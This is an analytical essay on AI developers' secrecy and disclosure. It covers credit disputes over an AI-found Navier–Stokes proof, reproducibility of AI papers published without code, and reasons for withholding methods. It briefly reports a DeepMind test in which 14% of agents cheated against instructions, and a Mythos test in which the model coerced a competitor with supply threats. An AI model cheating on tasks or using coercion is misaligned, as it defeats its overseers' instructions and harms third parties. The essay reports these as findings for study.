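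It is even harder for outsiders to trace whether a model used private material. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts on related problems into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

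Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that the company also says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. Chen's statement would rule out a search during the attempt, but it does not clearly cover training, because a model can use what it learned in training without searching for anything. Buckmaster's question therefore remains open, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI trained the model on his drafts.

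Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI has said that the model solved a problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, using an entirely different method from the pair's. Specialists can check this by comparing the proofs. If he is right, direct copying is less likely, although a different proof could still have started from the same tip about which problem to attack.

Records of what the agents read would be better evidence than a statement about what OpenAI allowed them to read. The Next Web mentions a test in which DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 formalised conjectures, and 14% cheated after DeepMind had told them not to. So an instruction to avoid private data, or to work without the internet, is weak evidence that every agent obeyed.

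### Who deserves the credit?

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on fluid equations for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. According to Willison's summary, they later heard that OpenAI had heard a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major open problem. They contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach.

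OpenAI says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It says it set its internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, inspired by "these rumors" and by the model's improvement. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information about his work had reached the company. Both sides therefore agree that the rumours came before the prompts, but they disagree about whether OpenAI learned a research direction from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that it did.

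Even a vague rumour that somebody had solved the problem could have helped. Companies rarely spend millions of dollars on a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades, and such news would make the gamble more attractive. Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* describes the pair's stronger allegation that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denied this too.

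The two sides also disagreed over authorship. OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write a paper about its result, but it would not invite Alpöge to be a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says OpenAI pressed him about publication and authorship in calls on 6 September, and he took some remarks as threats to his career. OpenAI disputes his description. The Next Web had not verified the allegations, and no independent account of the calls had emerged.

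The pair's preprints concern the Euler equations and two other models of fluid flow, so they are not a rival proof of the Navier–Stokes result. The dispute is over who contributed the ideas behind that result. OpenAI could help settle it by publishing its prompts with their dates. Prompts that only stated the problem would support the company's account. If they suggested the pair's method, they would support Buckmaster's account and leave OpenAI with much less reason to say that its model found the proof alone.

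Outsiders can examine some credit disputes without access to private records. When OpenAI published its August results, it said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, a description Willison quoted at the time. One problem concerned sofic groups, which mathematicians can approximate using finite permutations. The mathematician Fournier-Facio objected that two recent papers had already made crucial advances. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in their paper, and blamed a "big PR machine" for the announcement. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

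The October papers may cite other authors better. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed this in the ones he looked at, according to Infobae. OpenAI's later promise to claim no academic credit may make disputes over authorship less bitter, but the company still benefits commercially when people believe that the ideas came from its model.

A dispute over an enzyme discovery depends on what researchers had told the model. On 23 September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

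The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because "helped" could mean that Claude supplied the main idea or that it drew out a small consequence of the group's idea. A laboratory could confirm every property of the enzymes without learning who worked them out, so readers would need to see what the researchers gave Claude and what it gave back.

### What would a procedure report repair?

A developer could answer many of these questions without releasing its model. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI tests AI systems on open mathematical problems, and its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how. Each model gets four runs per problem and up to a million tokens of output per run, and the document lists the tools available at launch, including web search. A reader who hears that a model has solved one of these problems therefore knows that it had four chances and could search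 the web.

For the October release, a minimal report would list all 4,000 or so problems, who proposed them and the outcome of each. It would also give the model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of runs, any human intervention and the total cost, including the failures. The advisory group had already asked for several of these. OpenAI presumably has most of this information, since it could not otherwise have reported averages and totals.

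Prompts can reveal human help that a summary leaves out. When Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, one prompt, quoted by Willison, included the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that somebody had already tried to steer the model towards harder problems, which readers could not have guessed from the results.

| Question | What a procedure report would add | What access to the model would add |
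|---|---|---|
| How many problems defeated the model? | A complete list | Only its performance on new runs |
| How much did people help? | Prompts and records of intervention | A test of whether it can manage without help |
| How often does one attempt succeed? | The developer's own figure | An independent estimate |
| How much depends on the harness? | A description of the harness | A comparison with other harnesses |
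| Did the training data contain the main idea? | Nothing, unless it also covers the training data | Hints, if the model can recite the source |
| Did earlier work influence the attempt? | Dated prompts and records of what the agents read | Very little |

Outsiders would still have to take the developer's word for the contents of a report, but a report would be more useful than a press statement because specific claims are easier to disprove. If OpenAI said it had run each problem once with a certain prompt, customers could later try that prompt, and former employees would know whether the company had left out other runs.

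Without access to the model, outsiders cannot measure its success rate themselves, change the prompt or try problems that OpenAI did not choose. To test the October claims, they would need the October version. If OpenAI releases only a later version, a failed rerun could mean either that the company exaggerated or that the model changed, and a success could come from improvements made since October. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping the October version available to researchers after it starts selling a newer one.

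## What happened when scientific AI papers appeared without code or models?

To check a company's claim that its AI system detects cancer or predicts how molecules fit together, outsiders have to run the system on new cases or build their own from the published description. This differs from a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can check without the model that wrote it. Several prominent papers appeared in *Nature* without code or a model. These papers are not a random sample, because most became well known only when other scientists objected.

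### Google's breast-screening system

In January 2020, researchers at Google Health and their partners reported that an AI system could read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) at least as well as radiologists in Britain and the United States. They did not release the trained model or its training code. They said that the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware, and that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with different software.

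Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They tabulated the essential settings for training the system's three neural networks, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes after each batch of examples. Of the 16 settings that applied, Google's researchers had omitted eight and left a ninth unclear. They had also left out how they randomly altered the training images, a step that can considerably affect performance.

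If each of the eight missing settings had five plausible values, an outsider would have 390,625 combinations to choose from. A skilled engineer could probably find one that worked reasonably well. But if the engineer's system did worse than Google's, nobody could tell whether Google had exaggerated or the engineer had guessed badly. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that the omissions had turned a scientific publication into the "promotion of a closed technology".

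Google's researchers replied in the same issue, in October 2020. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum but withheld the code, which they said consisted mostly of software Google had already published and routines for moving data around its own computers. They also withheld the model, writing that regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, that questions of liability were unresolved, and that releasing the model might expose information about the patients whose images it was trained on. They added that medical technology had to remain a "sustainable venture".

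The addendum made it easier to build a similar system, but outsiders still could not test Google's system. Researchers could at least apply for access to the larger of the two image collections, and another group had already published results on it. The critics had submitted their complaint within about a month of the paper's publication, so much of the nine-month wait was due to *Nature*'s handling.

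Meanwhile, outsiders learned a lot about the systems that developers had released. Stadnick, Witowski and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers*, ran five open systems on seven sets of mammograms from several countries. They measured the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen cancer case higher than a randomly chosen case without cancer, where 0.5 is no better than chance. One system scored 0.904 on images from the same collection as its training images but 0.454 on a set from New York. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* describes a separate test of four of the five systems, in which their scores were 0.256 to 0.361 lower than their developers had reported.

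Google's system was not among the five. Stadnick and colleagues said they would consider testing private models case by case, so a company could have asked for a comparison without publishing anything.

The main follow-up came from Google and its partners in Britain's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of a newer version on past mammograms from 115,973 women. The newer version caught 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the human reader.

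The researchers also ran the system at 12 screening sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. It still separated cancers from healthy cases well, but the threshold for recalling a woman, set on images from around 2016, was too low for 2023. At one of the two screening services, the system would have recalled 12.3% of women, compared with 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's recall rate there fell to 10%.

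This study makes Google's original claim more credible, but it appeared six years later, tested a different version, and had Google employees among its authors. Outsiders with a copy of the 2020 model and some recent mammograms might have found the problem with the threshold much sooner.

### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, and other scientists adapted it for tasks such as designing new proteins. In May 2024, DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The companies withheld the code, offered researchers only a website where they could submit molecules, and barred commercial use.

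A website is adequate for looking up one protein, but not for testing the program thoroughly. If a site accepted 20 requests a day, a laboratory would need 250 days to try 5,000 combinations of protein and drug.

Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled "emails flying" between scientists within an hour of publication, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. She and nine others submitted a letter to *Nature* on 14 May, she told Retraction Watch. Undark reports that they considered the disclosure "appropriate for an announcement on a company website" but not for a scientific paper. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May.

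The journal and the company seemed to give different reasons for the missing code. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, appeared to suggest that it was withheld because of biosecurity and ethical concerns, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind had said that the website balanced researchers' access against the company's commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. The terms of the later release restrict what people may use the code for, which fits the commercial explanation better. The restrictions on the weights fit either explanation, because approving each applicant could keep out both competitors and dangerous users.

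DeepMind responded to the letter by promising on X to release a version for academics within six months. An opinion article in Undark objected that a post on X was not a binding agreement, but DeepMind kept the promise. On 11 November 2024, it released the code for anyone to download for non-commercial purposes, but only academics could request the weights. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval for the weights took two or three days.

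Drug companies therefore still had a reason to want their own version. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes OpenFold3, an open rebuild that appeared in October 2025. Woody Sherman, the founder of a drug-discovery company, chairs the project's executive committee. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-2, an open model that can also predict how strongly a potential drug will stick to a protein. Briefly's *An AlphaFold 4* reports that models patterned on AlphaFold 3 have come close to matching its performance.

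"Close" is a loose description, and a fair comparison would need to test the models on structures that none of them had seen in training. Still, the people who rebuilt the model evidently learned enough from the published description and their own experiments to reproduce most of the original's performance.

### AlphaGenome and the Isomorphic drug-design engine

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have since handled two other biological systems very differently. DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene will be. DeepMind described it in a preprint in June 2025 and later in *Nature*. It released the weights, the code for running the model, and the complete training and test data.

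Researchers can therefore examine how AlphaGenome's training data shaped its errors, but they could not do this with Google's breast-screening system. The licence for this release is also non-commercial. According to Particle News' *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGenome, an AI That Predicts Gene Regulation*, AlphaGenome equalled or beat specialist models in 25 of 26 evaluations, and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics centre in Britain, tested it on roughly 500,000 new experiments. The outlet interprets the outside tests as supporting its use in research but not yet in medical care. Kristian Helin, head of the Institute of Cancer Research in London, called AlphaGenome "a major advance in computational genomics" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome*.

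Isomorphic Labs announced its drug-design engine, IsoDDE, on 10 February 2026 in a 27-page technical report. It predicts how proteins interact with potential drugs, where on a protein a drug might attach, and the structures of antibodies. Scientific American found that the report gave "scant insight into how to achieve similar results", and the company is keeping the system for itself. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs described the results as a preview of "a subset of IsoDDE's capabilities".

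Scientists were impressed by Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE anyway, and one headline called it "An AlphaFold 4", but they were reacting to the company's own figures. The most striking figure, reported in The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, is that IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on combinations of proteins and small molecules that differ greatly from the training data. If, for example, AlphaFold 3 predicted 20 out of 100 combinations correctly and IsoDDE predicted 40, academics with the list of combinations could rerun AlphaFold 3 to confirm its score, but they would have to trust the company about IsoDDE's. They also couldn't test IsoDDE on another 100 combinations to see whether its advantage holds.

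Scientists learned less about IsoDDE than about AlphaFold 3, but Isomorphic Labs did avoid one fault they had found with AlphaFold 3. Their letter had objected to company-style disclosure in a scientific journal. IsoDDE's report was not presented as a journal article, so the company was not using *Nature*'s name to give it credibility.

### Google's chip-placement program

Computer chips contain large components called macros, such as blocks of memory. Engineers have to place them so that the wires are short and the chip runs fast, without overheating or exceeding the available space. Mirhoseini and Goldie (2021) compare the job to a game in which the pieces, the board and the conditions for winning all vary. With colleagues at Google, they reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that a program trained by reinforcement learning could take under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those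 of human experts.

Google released no code or data with the paper. In January 2022 it published Circuit Training, software that it said reproduced the method, but the data set and parts of the code were missing, according to slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego. In March 2023, 21 months after the original paper, the San Diego group presented its results in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The group had written open versions of the hidden components, identified discrepancies between Google's code and its paper, and created new test chips. It then compared Google's program with several alternatives and published all its scripts.

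In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) used this work and another independent evaluation to argue that Google's program did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it, and accepts some that make it worse, though less often as it runs. If it does better, Google's program offers little to anyone who cares only about the finished layout. Markov also argued that errors had undermined the integrity of Google's paper. A later meta-analysis, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, makes much the same case from the same two evaluations, so it should not count as another failed replication.

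Google's authors replied that the San Diego team had not followed the published method. They said the team had used less computing power and had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips before it starts on a new one. This is a serious objection, because learning from earlier chips was central to the paper. But Google had not released the chips its own program had practised on, so the team could not have repeated that step exactly. Google published a pre-trained version in September 2024, more than three years after the paper.

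Failed replications are common in this field even without such disputes. Stadnick and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning studies that succeeded for 162 of them. Readers learn even less from a failure if the replicators had to guess part of the method.

Suppose readers initially give a method a 50% chance of working as claimed. If it works, a team with all the materials has a 90% chance of reproducing it, while a team that must guess some steps has a 40% chance. If it doesn't work, either team has a 5% chance of appearing to reproduce it anyway. A failure by the fully equipped team then lowers the probability that the method works to about 10%, while a failure by the guessing team lowers it only to about 39%.

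The San Diego team was between these two, since it had part of Google's code. Its results are reasonable grounds for doubting that Circuit Training beats the alternatives when used without pre-training, but they are weaker evidence about the system Google used internally. Google was in the best position to resolve this uncertainty, and withholding the materials made its own claim harder to defend.

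### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a preprint about its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and released the weights. It then submitted the work to *Nature*, which published it on 17 September. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

In response to reviewers' comments, DeepSeek described the kinds of data it had used, said more about R1's safety, and toned down language that made the model sound human. The supplementary material gave the training cost for the first time, about $294,000, according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*. That figure covers the extra training that turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1, but not the much larger cost of the existing model.

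Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper, said the company "basically showed its hand", as quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. That is generous about the data, because DeepSeek described the kinds of material it had used but, unlike DeepMind with AlphaGenome, did not release the material. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher questions the claims that R1 was innovative and low-cost, as well as the review, and calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

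Outsiders needed these extra details less than they would have with Google's breast-screening system, because they already had R1's weights. People had downloaded the model about 10.9 million times, and any of them could test its answers without asking DeepSeek. Peer review mainly improved the account of how DeepSeek had built it.

*Nature*'s reviewers had also examined AlphaFold 3, but the paper still appeared without code. Peer review can get a developer to disclose more, but how much depends on what the editors require and what the developer is willing to share. DeepSeek had already released its model, so it had less to lose by explaining it.

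### Where rebuilding worked

The table shows how long outsiders waited for some of the missing material, or for work that partly replaced it.

| What outsiders were waiting for | Months after the original paper |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3: code, and weights for academics | 6 |
| Chip placement: partial code | 7 |
| Breast screening: missing training settings | 9 |
| AlphaFold 3: OpenFold3, an open rebuild | 17 |
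| Chip placement: the San Diego team's assessment | 21 |
| Breast screening: Google's larger study of a newer version | 74 |

Openness would not have removed all of these delays. Kelly and colleagues needed more than three years of follow-up to learn which women developed cancer, and the San Diego team would have needed time to design fair tests even with complete code. But the San Diego team also had to write software that Google already had, and the scientists rebuilding AlphaFold 3 spent months recreating an existing program.

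Rebuilding worked best for AlphaFold 3, probably in large part because of the data. Biologists have deposited experimentally measured protein structures in a public archive for decades, so rebuilders could train on much the same data as DeepMind and measure their progress against known structures. The San Diego team could not get Google's chip designs. Breast-screening researchers could apply for one of Google's two image collections, but Google could not share the other, which belonged to an American hospital system. These researchers mostly developed and compared their own systems instead.

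A successful rebuild is also more informative than a failed one. If an independent team follows the published description and gets nearly the same accuracy, the method must work at least that well, whatever is in the original code. This match doesn't prove that the original developer reported its results honestly, but most scientists care more about whether the method works.

A rebuilt model can be more useful than the original, as Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength suggest. If it is open, it can also compete with the product that the original developer was trying to protect. Isomorphic Labs has made IsoDDE harder to rebuild, because its report gives rivals an accuracy target but little guidance on how to reach it.

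## Why do developers withhold methods, and do the reasons hold?

A company that explains how to build its best system may soon have to compete with copies of it. Companies also say that criminals could misuse their work, and a few research groups fear that certain ideas would speed up AI before anyone knows how to control it. These reasons support different kinds of secrecy. Fear of criminals, for example, may justify keeping a model from the public for a few months, but not hiding how much electricity its training used.

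### Competition

Until 2023, outsiders could learn a lot about new AI systems from their developers' research papers, according to ZDNET's *Google's Gemini continues the dangerous obfuscation of AI technology* (2023). In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware, computing power, data or training method. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without matching either reason to particular omissions. That December, Google disclosed the size of only the smallest version of its first Gemini model.

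OpenAI published GPT-4's exam scores and showed that it could forecast some of the model's performance from much smaller models. Its charts counted the computing power used for GPT-4 as 1, so readers could judge the forecasts without learning the actual amount. Outsiders had to guess how GPT-4 was built. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calculated that a very large GPT-4 would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3. It speculated that OpenAI had instead built something like a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each piece of text.

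Publishing a training method helps rivals much more than publishing a proof. Suppose Fennimore AI, the invented company, finds a way to train the same model with 20% less computing power. If a rival that spends $1 billion on each training run learned the method, it would save $200 million on its next model and could save again on the one after. A proof settles only one theorem, and a rival that reads it, or even trains a model on it, still lacks the system that found it. Fennimore gets credit for publishing the proof and reveals little beyond the fact that a model can solve such a problem.

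One objection is that companies can profit from research without keeping it secret. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) pointed out that copying an idea takes time, so its originator has a head start even after publishing. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a better way to dig its own ore. Secrecy can also make hiring harder, because researchers like to build a reputation by publishing.

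These advantages may not be enough when a model is very expensive to train and competitors release new ones every few months. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to withhold a new technique, but that reason weakens as the technique ages or rivals discover it themselves.

### Could secrecy make the race safer?

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also considered whether openness would be good for the world. He distinguished several kinds of openness, since a developer can separately share its code, scientific ideas, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

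In the short term, he expected sharing code and algorithms to do mostly good by letting more people use them. The medium term was less clear. A rule that forced every company to be open might reduce spending on research, because companies would find it harder to recover their costs. But it would also spare them from duplicating each other's work and fighting over patents.

He worried mainly about the final stage of a race to build AI that surpasses people. If every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be close to the front. Suppose the leader finishes a system but needs six more months to make it safe. If it is a year ahead, it can do that work and keep its lead, but if it is only two months ahead, a less careful competitor will overtake it, so it may be tempted to skip the work. A small lead could also tempt it to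 skip a safety measure that makes the system much slower.

By this argument, keeping methods secret for profit may also protect the public. But Bostrom also thought that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and that it lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but was much less sure about source code, scientific ideas and capabilities. Anthropic's policy of publishing safety research but generally not capabilities research fits this division well.

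But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and developers that keep their methods secret are not obliged to do that. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. It delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. But it was not slowing development broadly in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

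### Misuse, from GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It released the versions in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

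Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could do the same. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that researchers needed access to build defences. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* judges that the fear of mass misinformation "ended up being overblown".

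Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined this dispute and proposed a better test for such cases, which is whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. The attackers who gain most can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Publishing code helps those who could not write it, and publishing weights helps those who could not afford the training. The students who replicated GPT-2 therefore showed that capable programmers could rebuild it, but not that a typical spammer could.

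Whether disclosure helps defenders depends largely on whether a remedy exists and how quickly it can spread. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Locks take longer to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building with another kind of lock.

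Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the locks. They described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect artificial voices, but somebody would have to monitor calls, and the software would sometimes flag real voices. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they considered only security and deliberately left out the other benefits of science.

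The argument for withholding is stronger for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. RTÉ reported that within weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, some of them unnoticed for decades. It was also far better than earlier Claude models at exploiting them. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies.

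Anthropic published a detailed system card for Mythos, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. In one test, described in Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), the model ran a business. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and threatened to cut off supplies to control prices. Other developers could use the description to look for similar behaviour in their own models, and it gave hackers nothing they could use.

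A head start on Mythos is more useful to defenders than one on GPT-2 was, because they can patch software before attackers find the flaws. Competitors will eventually build equally capable models, but even a short delay gives software makers time to release fixes. Meanwhile, a company without access may be exposed to flaws that better-connected companies have already fixed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that selective access gives AI developers influence over which defenders get the best tools.

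The case for withholding Mythos itself is stronger than the case for withholding how Anthropic trained it. A small criminal gang could use a copy of the model, but would need enormous computing power to use the training method. Publishing the method would therefore mainly help other companies and governments. A few governments might be dangerous enough to justify keeping the method secret, but a developer that cites misuse should explain whether it is worried about those governments or about ordinary criminals.

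### Hazardous ideas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Its *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI feared that an idea about making AI safe might also make it more powerful, and used two branches of mathematics as examples. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something similar would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI thought its own ideas could turn out to be of either type, and that it might take years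 to find out which.

It also said that its researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. When working in public, they tended to avoid any line of thought that might prove dangerous, which could include the most important ones.

Outsiders could not check whether the unpublished ideas were dangerous, or whether they were any good. MIRI also had reasons unrelated to danger. It considered its early work too confused to be much use to anyone else, and it wanted to spend its time on research instead of explanation. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outside researchers, which it called "a real cost", but argued that others would benefit more from a clear theory later, as physicists benefited more from Maxwell's equations than from Michael Faraday's earlier notebooks. That argument is reasonable for a small group whose notes nobody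 has to rely on, but not for a company that sells its models to millions of people.

Conjecture, a London start-up, adopted a more formal scheme for ideas that could speed up AI development. Its *Information Hazard Policy* sorts projects into secret, private and public tiers. Staff may share secret projects only with named individuals, and private projects only with named groups, which can include outside researchers. They may discuss public projects with anyone. Each secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it. The people who know a secret can agree in writing to share particular facts about it more widely.

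Conjecture justified the tiers by calculating the risk of leaks. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each, it falls to about 21%. Telling fewer people therefore makes a leak much less likely, even when everyone is fairly trustworthy.

Conjecture's rules make it easier to keep a project secret than to publish it. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders they consult agree. If ten members each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time. Conjecture accepted this bias because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

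Conjecture's policy covers only ideas that could speed up AI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture also tells staff to admit they are keeping secrets if asked. These safeguards are useful because employees can object if a manager uses the policy to hide bad news. Outsiders can't do the same, since Conjecture prefers not to reveal even how many secret projects it has.

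### What can silence tell outsiders?

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why companies may volunteer information about themselves rather than keep it secret when disclosure is free and truthful.

Suppose each company has a result whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worthless) to 1 (superb). Outsiders know the result exists, and if a company withholds it, they value it at the average quality of all withheld results. If every company stayed silent, that average would be 0.5, so any company with a better result would disclose it. The average among the rest would then fall to 0.25, and companies above 0.25 would disclose too. This would continue until outsiders assumed that any company that stayed silent had a worthless result.

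Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosing, *c*, such as the help it gives competitors. A company that discloses ends up with *x* − *c*. If companies withhold every result below some threshold *t*, a silent company ends up with the average of the withheld results, *t*/2. A company at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c* as long as *c* is below one half.

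| Cost of disclosing, *c* | The company discloses results above | Share of results withheld | Value outsiders give to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | Never discloses | 100% | 0.5 |

Suppose that disclosing a theorem lowers Fennimore's payoff by 0.05 and disclosing a training method lowers it by 0.4. Fennimore publishes a theorem of quality 0.7, because it gets 0.65 by publishing and 0.05 by staying silent. It keeps a training method of the same quality secret, because it gets 0.3 by publishing and 0.4 by staying silent. Fennimore's mathematicians therefore look more open than its engineers, although both groups follow the same rule and produce equally good work. Outsiders can infer that an unpublished theorem is poor, but an unpublished training method could be anything from useless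 to very good.

Fennimore can also gain by being vague about its costs. Suppose outsiders think that *c* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.4. If they assign a value of *m* to anything withheld, the disclosure thresholds are *m* + 0.05 and *m* + 0.4, and *m* must equal the average value of everything withheld. That gives *m*² = 0.08125, or *m* ≈ 0.285. A company whose cost is 0.05 now withholds everything below about 0.335 instead of 0.1, because outsiders can't rule out that it is protecting something valuable. A developer makes its costs similarly hard to judge when it cites competition and safety together without tying either to particular facts.

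In the model, every result in a line of research costs the same to disclose, but a better training method probably costs more to give away. Suppose disclosure is free for methods valued below 0.8 and costs 0.6 for those above. A company would then withhold methods below about 0.43, because they are too weak to impress anyone, and those above 0.8, because they are too valuable to give away. It would publish only those in between, and outsiders could not tell whether a company that published nothing had failed or made a breakthrough.

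Outsiders also often don't know that a result exists, so they can't mark a company down for withholding it. DeepMind staff, for example, say the company blocks some papers, and outsiders may never hear of the experiments in them. The assumption that disclosures are truthful is safe for a proof that anyone can check, but much less so for a benchmark score from a model that nobody else can run. A real company also has several audiences, and news of a powerful model might please investors but alarm regulators.

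The model also counts only harm to the company. If publishing a hacking tool would harm its developer by 0.05 but harm everyone else much more, the developer would publish too readily. If publishing something would help science a great deal but the company only a little, the company would publish too rarely. Companies acting in their own interest may therefore disclose the wrong things even without any deception.

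### Can outsiders tell safety from self-interest?

Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview fits both motives. The company said in the system card that it decided against a general release because the model was so much more capable than its predecessors, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new model is so scarily powerful it won't be released*. But a shortage of computing power might also explain the decision. *Release tension* notes that Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos as for its best public model and had recently limited customers' use of Claude. Restricting the strongest models also gives their makers more power over companies such as Cursor, whose coding tool lets customers switch between models.

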